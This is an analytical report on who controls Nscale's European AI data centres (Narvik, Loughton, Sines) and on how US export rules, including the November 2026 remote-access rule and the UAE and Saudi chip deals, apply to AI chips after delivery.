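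OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, citing energy prices and the regulatory environment. According to Mobile Europe, the company was waiting for the right conditions, and a spokesperson said it would "continue to explore" the project. Energy prices are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because within a week of the pause OpenAI also gave up its direct deal in Norway, where power at Narvik is cheap. Money was tight in both cases. OpenAI had cut its infrastructure plans from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion by 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*.

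The evidence that Google replaced OpenAI in London is thin. ITPro and The Decoder both repeat a single Bloomberg report from April 2026 that Google would rent the Nscale capacity. Both place it in London, but neither names the site or gives its size. The site was probably not Loughton, because Microsoft was still the tenant there and the only announced customer. A Google deal is consistent with Nscale's prospectus, which shows about $15 billion in commitments from customers other than Microsoft and Anthropic, but Google may not be one of them.

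OpenAI does not appear to have restarted Stargate UK by early December 2026. The project has no opening date, and it is unclear whether any chips have been bought for it.

Loughton has since lost its tenant, Microsoft, as well. The plan was for 50 megawatts, expandable to 90, with about 23,000 GB300 chips running Azure from early 2027. In March 2026 the Guardian found the site was still a scaffolding yard. Then UK Power Networks, which owns the local electricity grid, reportedly told Nscale it could not supply enough power until the early to mid-2030s. Microsoft pulled out in October, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*. Microsoft told ITPro that the decision "relates to a single site". Nscale says it is still committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power.

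Eriksen called the loss a "minor contract" and said it was expected. Aker, Nscale's largest investor, had an obvious reason to play it down shortly before the share sale, but The Insider, drawing on the Financial Times, puts the Loughton deal at $3 billion, or about 3 per cent of Nscale's total, which supports his description. The loss mattered more to the British government, since ministers had promoted Loughton as the country's biggest sovereign AI data centre. TechRadar's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* reported no replacement customer.

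### Sines in Portugal

At Sines, on the Portuguese coast, control is divided among more companies than at Narvik. Start Campus, a Portuguese company, is building and operating the data centre campus as landlord. It is partly owned by the New York investment firm Davidson Kempner. Nscale installs the chips, and Microsoft rents them.

The first building at Sines has more than 12,600 GB300s for Microsoft, and Nscale announced in May 2026 that it would add over 66,000 Rubin chips from late 2027. Nscale is putting €465 million into a second building of 200 megawatts and €230 million into shared infrastructure, but did not say whether this gives it any ownership of that building. The first batch of chips would draw around 20 megawatts, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. Nscale treated that batch as already deployed in its May statement,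 so Sines probably has more working AI chips for a US tenant than Narvik does.

If Nscale failed, Start Campus would still have the building and the power connection at Sines, and Microsoft might persuade the lenders to let it take over the chips without moving them. At Narvik, Nscale owns the site and very likely the chips, so Microsoft would have to deal with whoever took control of Nscale or its local subsidiary.

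### Owning a site and renting from a neocloud

Some US companies own their European data centres outright. Google, for example, bought an old paper mill at Hamina in Finland in 2009 and turned it into a data centre. It owns the land, buildings and machines, and runs the site and its control plane itself. Google can therefore stop any machine there and give it to another user without asking a landlord or a neocloud. The US government could also reach every layer except the power supply and the local staff through an order to Google alone. How much of the site is suited to training AI models is not public.

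Microsoft is a tenant at Narvik and Sines, and Nscale can rent the chips to someone else once Microsoft's contracts end. Microsoft's agreements with Nscale, including those in Texas, all end by December 2033, when the first chips at Narvik will be about six years old. The buildings and grid connections will keep their value for longer, and Microsoft has no known claim to them.

Renting also makes it easier to leave a site. Microsoft dropped Loughton when the power did not arrive, and Nscale was left with the site. Google could not leave Hamina as cheaply, because it owns the site. An owner that wants to use a site less has to let expensive equipment stand idle, sell it or find other work for it, while a tenant can sometimes wait for its contract to end and leave the neocloud to deal with the unused equipment.

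The neocloud's nationality also matters. The British government's plans also rely on CoreWeave, an American neocloud, according to Mint's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's UK AI data centre project*. If a tenant left a CoreWeave site, an American company would still run the chips, and Washington could still give it orders. By contrast, if Microsoft left Narvik, there might be no US company on the site.

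So far, when a US company has withdrawn, another has usually taken over. OpenAI's role lasted less than nine months after the launch at Narvik and less than seven in Britain, and in both places another US company took the capacity or reportedly did so. But OpenAI had never signed for Narvik, and Microsoft was already there, so the change at Narvik was partly an existing tenant expanding. Both changes also happened while other companies were short of computing capacity, which might not be true in a slowdown. No company is known to have replaced Microsoft at Loughton, where there is no power for a new tenant.

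The table covers the sites that US companies rent, or planned to rent, through Nscale.

| Site | Land and building | Chips | Operator | Tenant | Size announced | Size running | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | Nscale | Probably Nscale | Nordscale for the site; control plane unclear | Microsoft; OpenAI through Microsoft, as planned | 230 MW, with a possible 290 MW more | None confirmed | November 2026 |
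| Stargate UK | Unclear | Unclear | Nscale, as announced | OpenAI, paused | Unclear | None confirmed | Early December 2026 |
| Nscale capacity in London | Probably Nscale | Probably Nscale | Unclear | Google, as reported | Unclear | Unclear | April 2026 |
| Loughton, UK | Nscale | None installed | Nscale, as planned | None known; Microsoft left | 50 MW, expandable to 90 MW | None | November 2026 |
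| Sines, Portugal | Start Campus; Nscale is helping to pay for the second building | Probably Nscale | Start Campus for the site; control plane unclear | Microsoft | 12,600 GB300 and over 66,000 Rubin chips | Probably the 12,600 GB300s, about 20 MW | May 2026 |

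## What power does US export law keep over chips already delivered?

US export law still applies to an advanced AI chip after delivery, even if an American company no longer owns or uses it. If Microsoft left Narvik, the law would still cover the chips there. But most of the current rules are meant to keep computing power away from China and other arms-embargoed countries. As of early December 2026, they would not stop a European lab from taking over a cluster in Norway and training a frontier model on it.

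### How the law applies abroad

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology that are "subject to the EAR", which includes anything shipped from the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims jurisdiction over those too under its foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. BIS applies the rule to advanced chips worldwide. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), such a chip remains subject to the EAR after someone builds it into a foreign-made server. A rack of these chips that an English company buys from a Taiwanese factory and installs in Norway is therefore within US jurisdiction.

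A chip can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* describes three events that can require one. An export sends the chip out of the United States, a re-export moves it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its end user or end use within the same foreign country. The in-country transfer matters most for an installed cluster, because it can happen without moving the machines.

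A transfer may need a licence depending on the item, the country, the user and what the item will be used for. Some rules cover every shipment of advanced chips to a given country. Others apply anywhere but only to certain customers or uses, and these usually depend on what the supplier knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the customer or use is restricted, so a supplier cannot avoid these rules by not asking.

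When a transfer needs a licence, BIS can attach conditions that last after delivery. For example, its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. If a transfer doesn't need a licence, BIS has nothing to attach such conditions to. The seller can still put limits in its contract, but enforcing them is then up to the seller.

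### How BIS checks, and what it can do to violators

BIS has only a few export control officers abroad, posted at a small number of US embassies and consulates. They visit buyers before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive, and they need the buyer's cooperation and often the host government's. If they cannot confirm that a buyer is genuine, BIS can add the buyer to its Unverified List, which makes the buyer harder to supply. Officers can check that the racks are in the right hall, but they can learn little from a visit about who is using them, because that information is in the records of whoever holds the control plane.

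The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) otherwise relies mostly on company records, tips and confessions. Several cases in its *News and Updates* show that penalties can come years after the violation. The German company Bosch sent about $72 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates between 2020 and 2024. Bosch reported itself, and BIS announced a $36 million penalty in June 2026. Although Bosch had shipped the goods from outside the United States, the foreign direct product rule gave BIS jurisdiction. In February 2026 the US equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegal shipments to China in 2021 and 2022. The penalty was twice the value of the shipments, the most that the law allows. A cloud company can give a cluster to a new customer within the hour, so a penalty four years later would have to work mainly as a deterrent.

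BIS can also act against people who had no part in the original violation. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) explains that General Prohibition 10 forbids dealing in an item involved in a violation, and that BIS interprets this to include merely using the item. Financing such a transaction can also break the rule. Penalties include fines, prison and the loss of export privileges. If Nscale transferred chips illegally, the new tenant and its bank could face penalties if they knew about the violation.

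BIS can also add a foreign company to its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to deal with it. BIS usually refuses these licences. According to Mondaq's article, BIS has warned that it may list a foreign company for acting against US interests even if the company has broken no export rule. A listing does not switch off chips the company already has, but it stops the company from getting new chips, spare parts and controlled software. This would hurt a growing neocloud faster than a landlord with a finished cluster.

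The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may have to name a listed company's subsidiaries one by one. In September 2025 it made the list apply automatically to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, but it later suspended this change until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). PolicyRisk's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech*, an automated digest of federal notices, reports that the suspension has been extended to 10 January 2027.

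### The operator duties of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which let approved foreign data centre operators receive chips without a licence for each shipment if they accepted continuing supervision. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give details of their customers and security, and that the host government would have to assure the US government that the technology would be safe. Approved operators also had to file reports, and they could transfer the chips within a country only to another of their own authorised sites.

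The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, went much further by requiring a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for 18 close partners. The list in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) includes Norway and the United Kingdom, but not Portugal, where Microsoft rents the Sines cluster, or any Gulf state.

The rule split the 2024 programme in two. Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could apply for "universal" status, which would let them build in most countries, while other companies could apply for approval in one country at a time. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes what universal status would have required:

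- An American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.
- No company could put more than 25 per cent outside the partner countries, or more than 7 per cent in any one country there.
- If one company owned the chips and another ran them, the operator needed universal status as well.
- The company had to tell BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre.

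It also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website for importers. These duties would have given BIS a fairly complete record of who owned and ran the largest clusters, and time to object before the chips moved.

The rule also made BIS control model weights for the first time. It added export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 to the control list, covering the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. Sending these weights to any other country would have required a licence or an exception, and BIS would normally have refused a licence if the recipient came from outside the partner countries. The control did not apply to models less powerful than the best model with published weights.

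The control on model weights also applied to training abroad, because a separate foreign direct product rule covered weights that anyone produced on controlled US chips and made them subject to the EAR. For example, a lab that trained a large closed model at Narvik, Norway, would have needed US permission to send the weights to Abu Dhabi. The AI Diffusion Rule would not, however, have stopped a French or German lab from renting the chips at Narvik, because its exception for partner countries covered transfers between companies from those countries.

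The AI Diffusion Rule is no longer in force. Companies were supposed to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, but that month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, formally repealed it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule removed the control on model weights, its foreign direct product rule and the Data Center Validated End-User programme. An older validated end-user programme, which is not specific to data centres, remains.

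### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The new rule instead addresses the rental of chips abroad. For years Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced US chips but could apparently rent them in other countries. BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that the EAR did not cover renting out computing, because the customer received no goods, software or technology, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became large importers of AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to data centres that served Chinese customers.

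Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of chip power. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country in BIS's group D:5 (China, Russia, Iran and 19 other arms-embargoed countries). BIS will decide applications case by case.

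The limit applies to the total across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work and data as a single system. A network connection is enough to link them. If Nscale ran its Narvik and Glomfjord sites as one pool, it could not stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between them.

Holland & Knight note that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The rule excludes systems that only rank or recommend products and content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.

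Suppliers must obtain information about the data centre's "know your customer" checks, including whether people or companies from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. In practice, Nvidia and the server makers would have to inspect data centres on BIS's behalf. They have some power over data centres that want more chips, but very little over those that have stopped buying.

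The rule also applies to changes after delivery, which makes it the most relevant export rule for installed clusters. If a data centre starts providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips have not moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this binds an operator that had no part in importing the hardware, and that American operators get no exemption. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the buyer about the restriction, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The warning makes it harder for the buyer to claim later not to have known about the restriction.

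Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and applying by then is not enough. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would block further chip exports to them. It is less clear that continuing would itself be illegal. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

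WilmerHale questions whether the statute behind the EAR lets BIS regulate a computing service that a foreign company provides, as opposed to the export of a chip. BIS itself had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would settle the matter. Mike Lawler, a New York congressman, offered the House a version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* that expressly covers a foreign person's access to controlled items through a network connection. Congress has not passed it. A company fighting a penalty could therefore argue that BIS had claimed a power Congress had not yet granted, although most large operators depend too heavily on US chips to want to be the test case.

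### What 12 million TPP means in chips

A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs in a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 H100s stay under the limit and 758 exceed it. The table uses TPP values from *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, which calls its hardware conversions ballpark figures.

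| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip, as in the GB300 systems | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 GB300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four GB300 racks draw only a little over half a megawatt. The 12,600 GB300s at Sines total about 680 million TPP, 57 times the limit, so a restricted company could exceed it by renting less than 2 per cent of that cluster. The limit is also well below what frontier training requires. Running 16-bit calculations at 40 per cent of their top speed, a fairly typical rate for training, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS has therefore left a wide margin of safety against Chinese customers.

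### Why Washington has less hold over Norway than over Saudi Arabia

BIS requires a licence to send advanced chips to some countries, whoever the customer is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists these as the countries in BIS groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The November rule added those five because of the risk that chips would be diverted. Saudi Arabia is in group D:4. Entities on a special approved list for the UAE need no licence.

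Norway and the United Kingdom are on none of these lists. BIS can write limits on users, security and resale into the licence for a Saudi cluster and threaten to revoke it, but the cluster in Narvik has no such licence. The chips there are also subject to the EAR, but only the rules on particular users and uses apply. From January 2025 until November 2026, the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement technically covered Norway, but the rule's exception for partner countries would have allowed most shipments, and BIS never enforced the requirement.

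This makes sense for keeping chips away from China, since Norway is a NATO ally with its own export controls. It works less well for deciding which friendly company uses a cluster, because the US government has kept the most legal control over that choice in the host countries it trusts least and has almost none in those it trusts most.

### Two new tenants for a Norwegian site

Suppose Microsoft's first contract at Narvik has ended and Nscale still owns the 52,000 GB300s that Microsoft ordered. A lab headquartered in Paris, with European owners and no Chinese customers, offers to rent all of them to train a new model.

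Nscale can sign the lease without asking BIS. The chips are subject to the EAR, and a new tenant may count as a new end user, but Norway as a destination requires no licence, and the lab is neither on the Entity List nor under a parent in a restricted country. The 52,000 chips total about 2.8 billion TPP, more than 230 times the limit in section 744.24, but that limit counts only computing for restricted companies, and none of them gets any here. Older rules on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence would apply only if the lab's work served such a purpose in certain countries.

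Nscale would need a licence if a Chinese company trained its own models through the lab and Nscale knew, or had good reason to suspect, that the work used more than 12 million TPP. A small Chinese stake in the lab would not by itself make it a restricted company, but Nscale would have to check whether the investor had any control.

Now suppose the bidder is a Norwegian company whose ultimate parent is in Beijing, and it wants a tenth of the cluster. That share, 5,200 chips, would amount to about 281 million TPP, or 23 times the limit. This change in the chips' use would count as an in-country transfer, so Nscale would need a licence even though it is English, the tenant is Norwegian and the chips never leave the hall.

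If the same company rented only three racks, it would stay just below the limit, as long as Nscale didn't serve it from any other linked site, but an older rule might still apply. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to supply advanced chips "for" a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever the company operates. BIS says in its November 2026 rule that this requirement always covered cases where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing. Three racks could therefore need a licence in a very small data centre, but would not at Narvik.

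If the Chinese-owned company bought chips instead of renting them, the 12 million TPP limit would not matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the 2023 license requirement covers sales to Chinese-owned companies in third countries.

If Nscale ignored the rules, BIS could fine it, put it on the Entity List and warn others not to use or finance the machines. But BIS would need Norway's cooperation to send officers into the hall at Kvandal and remove the machines.

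### What would reach a friendly lab

No current rule addresses frontier training by an allied user. BIS does not require a lab in France or Britain to report a large training run on US chips, and it has set no limit on the run's size. If American labs paused frontier training, current export law would not make their European competitors pause too. The US government could change that in several ways, but each would be difficult.

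The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could add Norway to the list of countries where the chips require a licence. The November rule lets the Secretary of Commerce designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The licence requirement covers transfers within a country as well as shipments to it, but exempts recipients with US headquarters or a US parent. Microsoft could therefore probably continue as before, while a European lab that wanted the same chips might need permission. The effect would be close to requiring that the cluster stay under American control. However, BIS created the list for countries where chips might be diverted to China, so Norway would be an odd addition. BIS would also have to argue that renting the machines to a new customer counts as a transfer, even though the customer never takes possession of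 them.

Putting the lab on the Entity List would be more precise. It would keep new chips from the lab, and BIS might argue that a new lease was a transfer to a listed company. That argument is weaker than it would be for a Chinese tenant, because section 744.24 contains nothing about listed companies from allied countries. Listing Nscale would probably be more effective, since Nscale needs a steady supply of Nvidia's chips, but it would also harm Nscale's largest customers, Microsoft and Anthropic.

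BIS could also write a new end-use rule, perhaps modelled on section 744.24 but restricting an activity, such as unlicensed training runs above 10²⁶ operations, instead of a customer. The November rule treats a change of use as an in-country transfer, and the same approach could extend the new rule to chips already in place. Restoring the weights control would let BIS restrict where a finished model went. Under either rule, BIS would need reports from operators or checks built into the chips to know what a cluster was computing. The US government has a separate power to issue emergency orders to US companies, but these would not reach a cluster that had no US company left in it.

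The November rule took effect on the day it was published, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act fast once the administration has agreed on a text, but agreement may take longer. BIS issued the rule 18 months after it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all, even though it was aimed at China.

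## What have the UAE and Saudi Arabia promised in return for the chips?

The UAE has promised to keep advanced US chips away from China, secure them to standards worked out with Washington, and pay for data centres in the United States to match those it gets at home. In Saudi Arabia, Humain has accepted security and reporting conditions. Most of these terms are public only as summaries by officials and companies. The main exception is a BIS rule published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations*, which took effect on 10 July 2026. It lets certain users in the UAE receive chips without a licence and may have ended conditions that Microsoft and G42 accepted in earlier licences.

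### The deals of 2024 and 2025

Microsoft and G42 made the first promises to each other in April 2024, when Microsoft announced its investment in G42 and the companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Microsoft called the agreement binding and said the companies had developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. The New York Times reported that G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The following month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 in London's arbitration courts, so it would not have to sue in the UAE.

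Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between Microsoft and G42. Microsoft would have to bring any claim, and it would have reasons to settle a dispute quietly because it owns shares in G42 and has a large business in Abu Dhabi. Neither company appears to have published the text, so outsiders cannot tell which breaches would lead to a penalty.

The US and UAE governments agreed a framework in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. It covers the planned 5-gigawatt campus and broader cooperation on chips and AI. According to a White House summary, the UAE committed to align its national security regulations more closely with those of the United States and to prevent US technology from being diverted to anyone Washington has not approved. It also committed to invest in, build or finance US data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. The governments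 have released statements about the framework but do not seem to have published a full agreement.

It is unclear how the matching investment is measured. The White House summary compares the size and power of data centres, whereas Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the UAE would match the chips dollar for dollar. These measures could give different results, because how much computing a dollar buys depends on the price of land, power and chips. Core42's known US sites would total about 80 megawatts once finished, well short of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. But MGX was a founding investor in OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States, and a stake in a large American site might count as financing it. Neither government has published a tally of the matching investment.

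Microsoft obtained separate licences from the Biden and Trump administrations for its own data centres in the UAE. The company said it had done substantial work to meet the licences' cybersecurity and national security conditions, but it did not publish those conditions.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. It said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but again did not publish them. EnterpriseAM dates Saudi Arabia's memorandum with Washington on AI to the same month, six months after the UAE's framework. The White House said the memorandum gave the kingdom access to American systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence. Saudi Arabia also raised its general US investment pledge to nearly $1 trillion, but no public text ties the chips to a matching Saudi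 investment in American data centres.

### What the operators have to do, and who checks

G42 presents its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), as the framework for running chips that fall under US export controls. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes systems of this kind that certain UAE firms developed, but does not name the firms. They built the systems to meet extra US requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion attached to earlier approvals. Morgan Lewis expects these systems to shape what Washington asks of other companies in the region. G42 does not appear to have published the RTE's full terms, so it is hard to judge how far they go beyond ordinary practice at a well-run data centre.

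Customer screening, which means checking who a customer is and who owns it before giving it computing power, has a firmer public basis. The November 2026 rule effectively requires G42 to screen its customers even if the RTE does not, but only for ties to China and other restricted countries. There is no public evidence that G42 must turn away customers without such ties, such as a French lab.

Much less is known about reporting and audits. The Commerce Department has not said how often G42 or Humain must report, or whether they must name their customers. No public text seems to give US officials the right to enter a data hall unannounced or to read an operator's records. Access to the records would matter more than unannounced visits, because the records show who is using the chips.

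The exporter is the first to check on the buyer. Under BIS's licensing regulations, the exporter holds the licence, is responsible for most of its conditions, and must tell other parties in writing about any that apply to them. For G42 and Humain, the exporter is probably Nvidia or a company that builds servers with its chips. Microsoft was probably both exporter and user for its own shipments. If so, it has largely been checking its own compliance.

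According to a BIS document in the Federal Register, the US government also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the Emirati authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods. That cooperation should help against smugglers, but it would help less if the problem lay with G42, because the country's national security adviser controls the company. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that it isn't clear whether Humain has a similar arrangement. She suggests that compliance in the UAE "may seem more legible to Washington" for this reason.

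### The rule of July 2026

The July rule moved the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which BIS uses for concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and into A:5, the group of close partners that includes Norway and the United Kingdom. Advanced chips going to most A:5 countries need no licence unless the user or the use is a problem. But chips sent to the UAE, or transferred within it, still need a licence unless the "ultimate consignee" (the party that finally receives them) and every end user are on a published list. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) warns exporters that it is not enough for the purchaser to be on the list.

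The list is Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the EAR. Its terms for advanced chips are as follows:

| Recipient in the UAE | Does it need a licence? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces | No | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No | None |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
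| MGX | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and everyone else | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

The approved users can receive any number of chips, and their entries do not require them to report, allow inspections or match the chips with investment in the United States. BIS described the rule as consistent with the May 2025 framework but did not write the framework's promises into the regulation. If Abu Dhabi stopped financing American data centres, its ministries could keep receiving chips without a licence until BIS amended the list.

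BIS expected the whole rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year. That number understates the change, because one application can cover thousands of chips and, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, could take months.

OpenAI and Oracle, which are supposed to operate Stargate UAE, are both on the list. Anthropic is not, so it would need its own approval to receive chips in the UAE, though it could presumably rent computing there from Amazon or Google. Subsidiaries of the eight American companies are covered automatically, but G42's entry names only one subsidiary, and Core42 is listed separately. Khazna, G42's data-centre developer, may therefore need approval to own chips, though not to own a building.

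BIS gave two slightly different accounts of what happens to G42 and Core42 on 6 April 2027. In its introduction to the rule, it wrote that they would have to apply for authorisation unless they had become US companies by then. Under the regulation itself, which does not mention becoming a US company, their approval expires "absent subsequent notice by BIS". The law firm Covington reads the rule as letting the approval continue if the companies become American. On the regulation's wording alone, G42 would still need a notice from BIS to keep its approval, even if it had moved its headquarters to the United States.

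Other companies in the UAE can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, has 30 days to decide. The decision is based on US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply and its record. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. G42 and Core42 would use the same procedure after April, which gives them a reason to behave well until then, even if no licence condition requires it.

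The list survived the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. According to Covington, BIS had relied in July on that rule's worldwide licence requirement to keep the most powerful chips under licence in the UAE. Because the repeal would have ended that requirement, BIS wrote one for the UAE into the November rule, with an exception for transactions that involve only pre-approved entities, according to Holland & Knight.

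### Do the conditions in earlier licences still apply?

The licence conditions probably no longer apply, at least to chips whose users are now on the list. Under the licensing regulations, once items can be exported without a licence, exporters who shipped under one and foreign recipients who agreed to its conditions "are no longer bound by these conditions", according to the text on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) website in March 2026. Neither the July rule nor BIS's November rule amended that part of the regulations.

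This would mean that the security and reporting conditions lapsed on 10 July for Microsoft's roughly 82,000 A100-equivalents and for any chips that G42 received under its 2025 approval. Both companies would remain liable for earlier violations. Chips that arrived after 10 July without a licence never had such conditions.

BIS could argue for a narrower reading. The provision refers to items that no longer need a licence, and advanced chips still need one in the UAE when the user is not on the list, so the rule arguably exempted certain users rather than the chips themselves. But the provision seems intended to spare earlier buyers from requirements that new buyers of the same goods don't face, and that purpose fits Microsoft's case exactly. BIS does not appear to have published its view, so a company that wanted to stop reporting would be wise to ask first.

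If the conditions lapsed, they would probably not take effect again when G42's approval expires in April 2027, because the provision contains nothing about reviving them. G42 could keep and use the chips it already had, since that involves no new transfer. It would need a licence to add more, and BIS could attach conditions to that licence or ask for assurances before renewing G42's place on the list.

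Several other protections do not depend on the old licences. Chips in the UAE remain subject to the EAR, and passing them to a user not on the list requires a licence. BIS warned in the July rule that being on the list does not override its controls on particular users and uses, such as those aimed at Chinese companies and weapons programmes. General Prohibition 10 also applies, as does the November rule's limit on computing for restricted companies.

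Private contracts also survive a change in export law, including the 2024 assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 and any security terms that OpenAI or Oracle has negotiated. But the companies would have to enforce these promises themselves, at their own expense and against a business partner.

### Moving chips from Microsoft to a ministry, and then to a state company

Suppose Microsoft's subsidiary in the UAE sells ten racks, or 720 GB300 chips, to an Emirati ministry. The sale is an in-country transfer, and the ministry is on the list because it is a government agency. If the ministry is the only recipient and end user, Microsoft needs no licence. The July rule neither requires Microsoft to notify BIS nor limits how many racks it can sell.

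That sale removes much of the US government's control over the machines, because it could give orders to Microsoft as their American owner but cannot give orders to an Emirati ministry. That ministry could just as easily be the Ministry of Defence.

A year later the ministry passes the racks to a state-owned energy company. This time the ministry needs a licence, because BIS expressly excluded state-owned corporations from the approval for government agencies and the energy company is not itself on the list. The ministry would still need a licence if it hired the company as a contractor and the company took possession of the chips, since BIS excluded contractors too. If Microsoft had known from the start that the racks would end up at the energy company, the first sale would probably have needed a licence as well, because the company would have been one of the end users.

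If the ministry went ahead anyway, BIS would have trouble punishing it. Fining a friendly government's ministry would cause a diplomatic crisis and might be legally impossible. BIS could put the energy company on the Entity List and warn Nvidia, Microsoft and others that servicing the racks might itself be a violation. This would make the chips harder to maintain, but the energy company would still have them.

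More simply, the ministry could keep the racks and let the energy company use them over a network. In the EAR, an end user is someone who receives the goods and ultimately uses them, and a remote customer receives none. Under BIS's long-standing view that renting out computing is not an export, the ministry would need no licence, provided the energy company had no parent in a restricted country. BIS might now challenge this by extending its November argument about Chinese companies that are a data centre's main remote user. But the rule behind that argument is worded differently, and BIS has not applied the argument to the UAE list. The list therefore controls who holds the chips much better than who uses them.

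### Saudi Arabia's revocable licence

The July rule does not mention Saudi Arabia, which remains in Country Group D:4. Both steps of the example above would therefore need a licence if they took place in Riyadh, unless the existing licence named all the recipients as approved end users and allowed them to pass the chips along. The November rule's exemption for American companies applies only to the five countries that rule added to the licence requirement, so a US cloud company needs a licence for its Saudi cluster too.

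Because the licence requirement remains, the provision that ends old conditions does not apply to Humain, and the security and reporting terms of its 2025 approval should still be in force. BIS can probably still enforce Humain's terms but may no longer be able to enforce G42's, even though the two companies received approvals of the same size at the same time.

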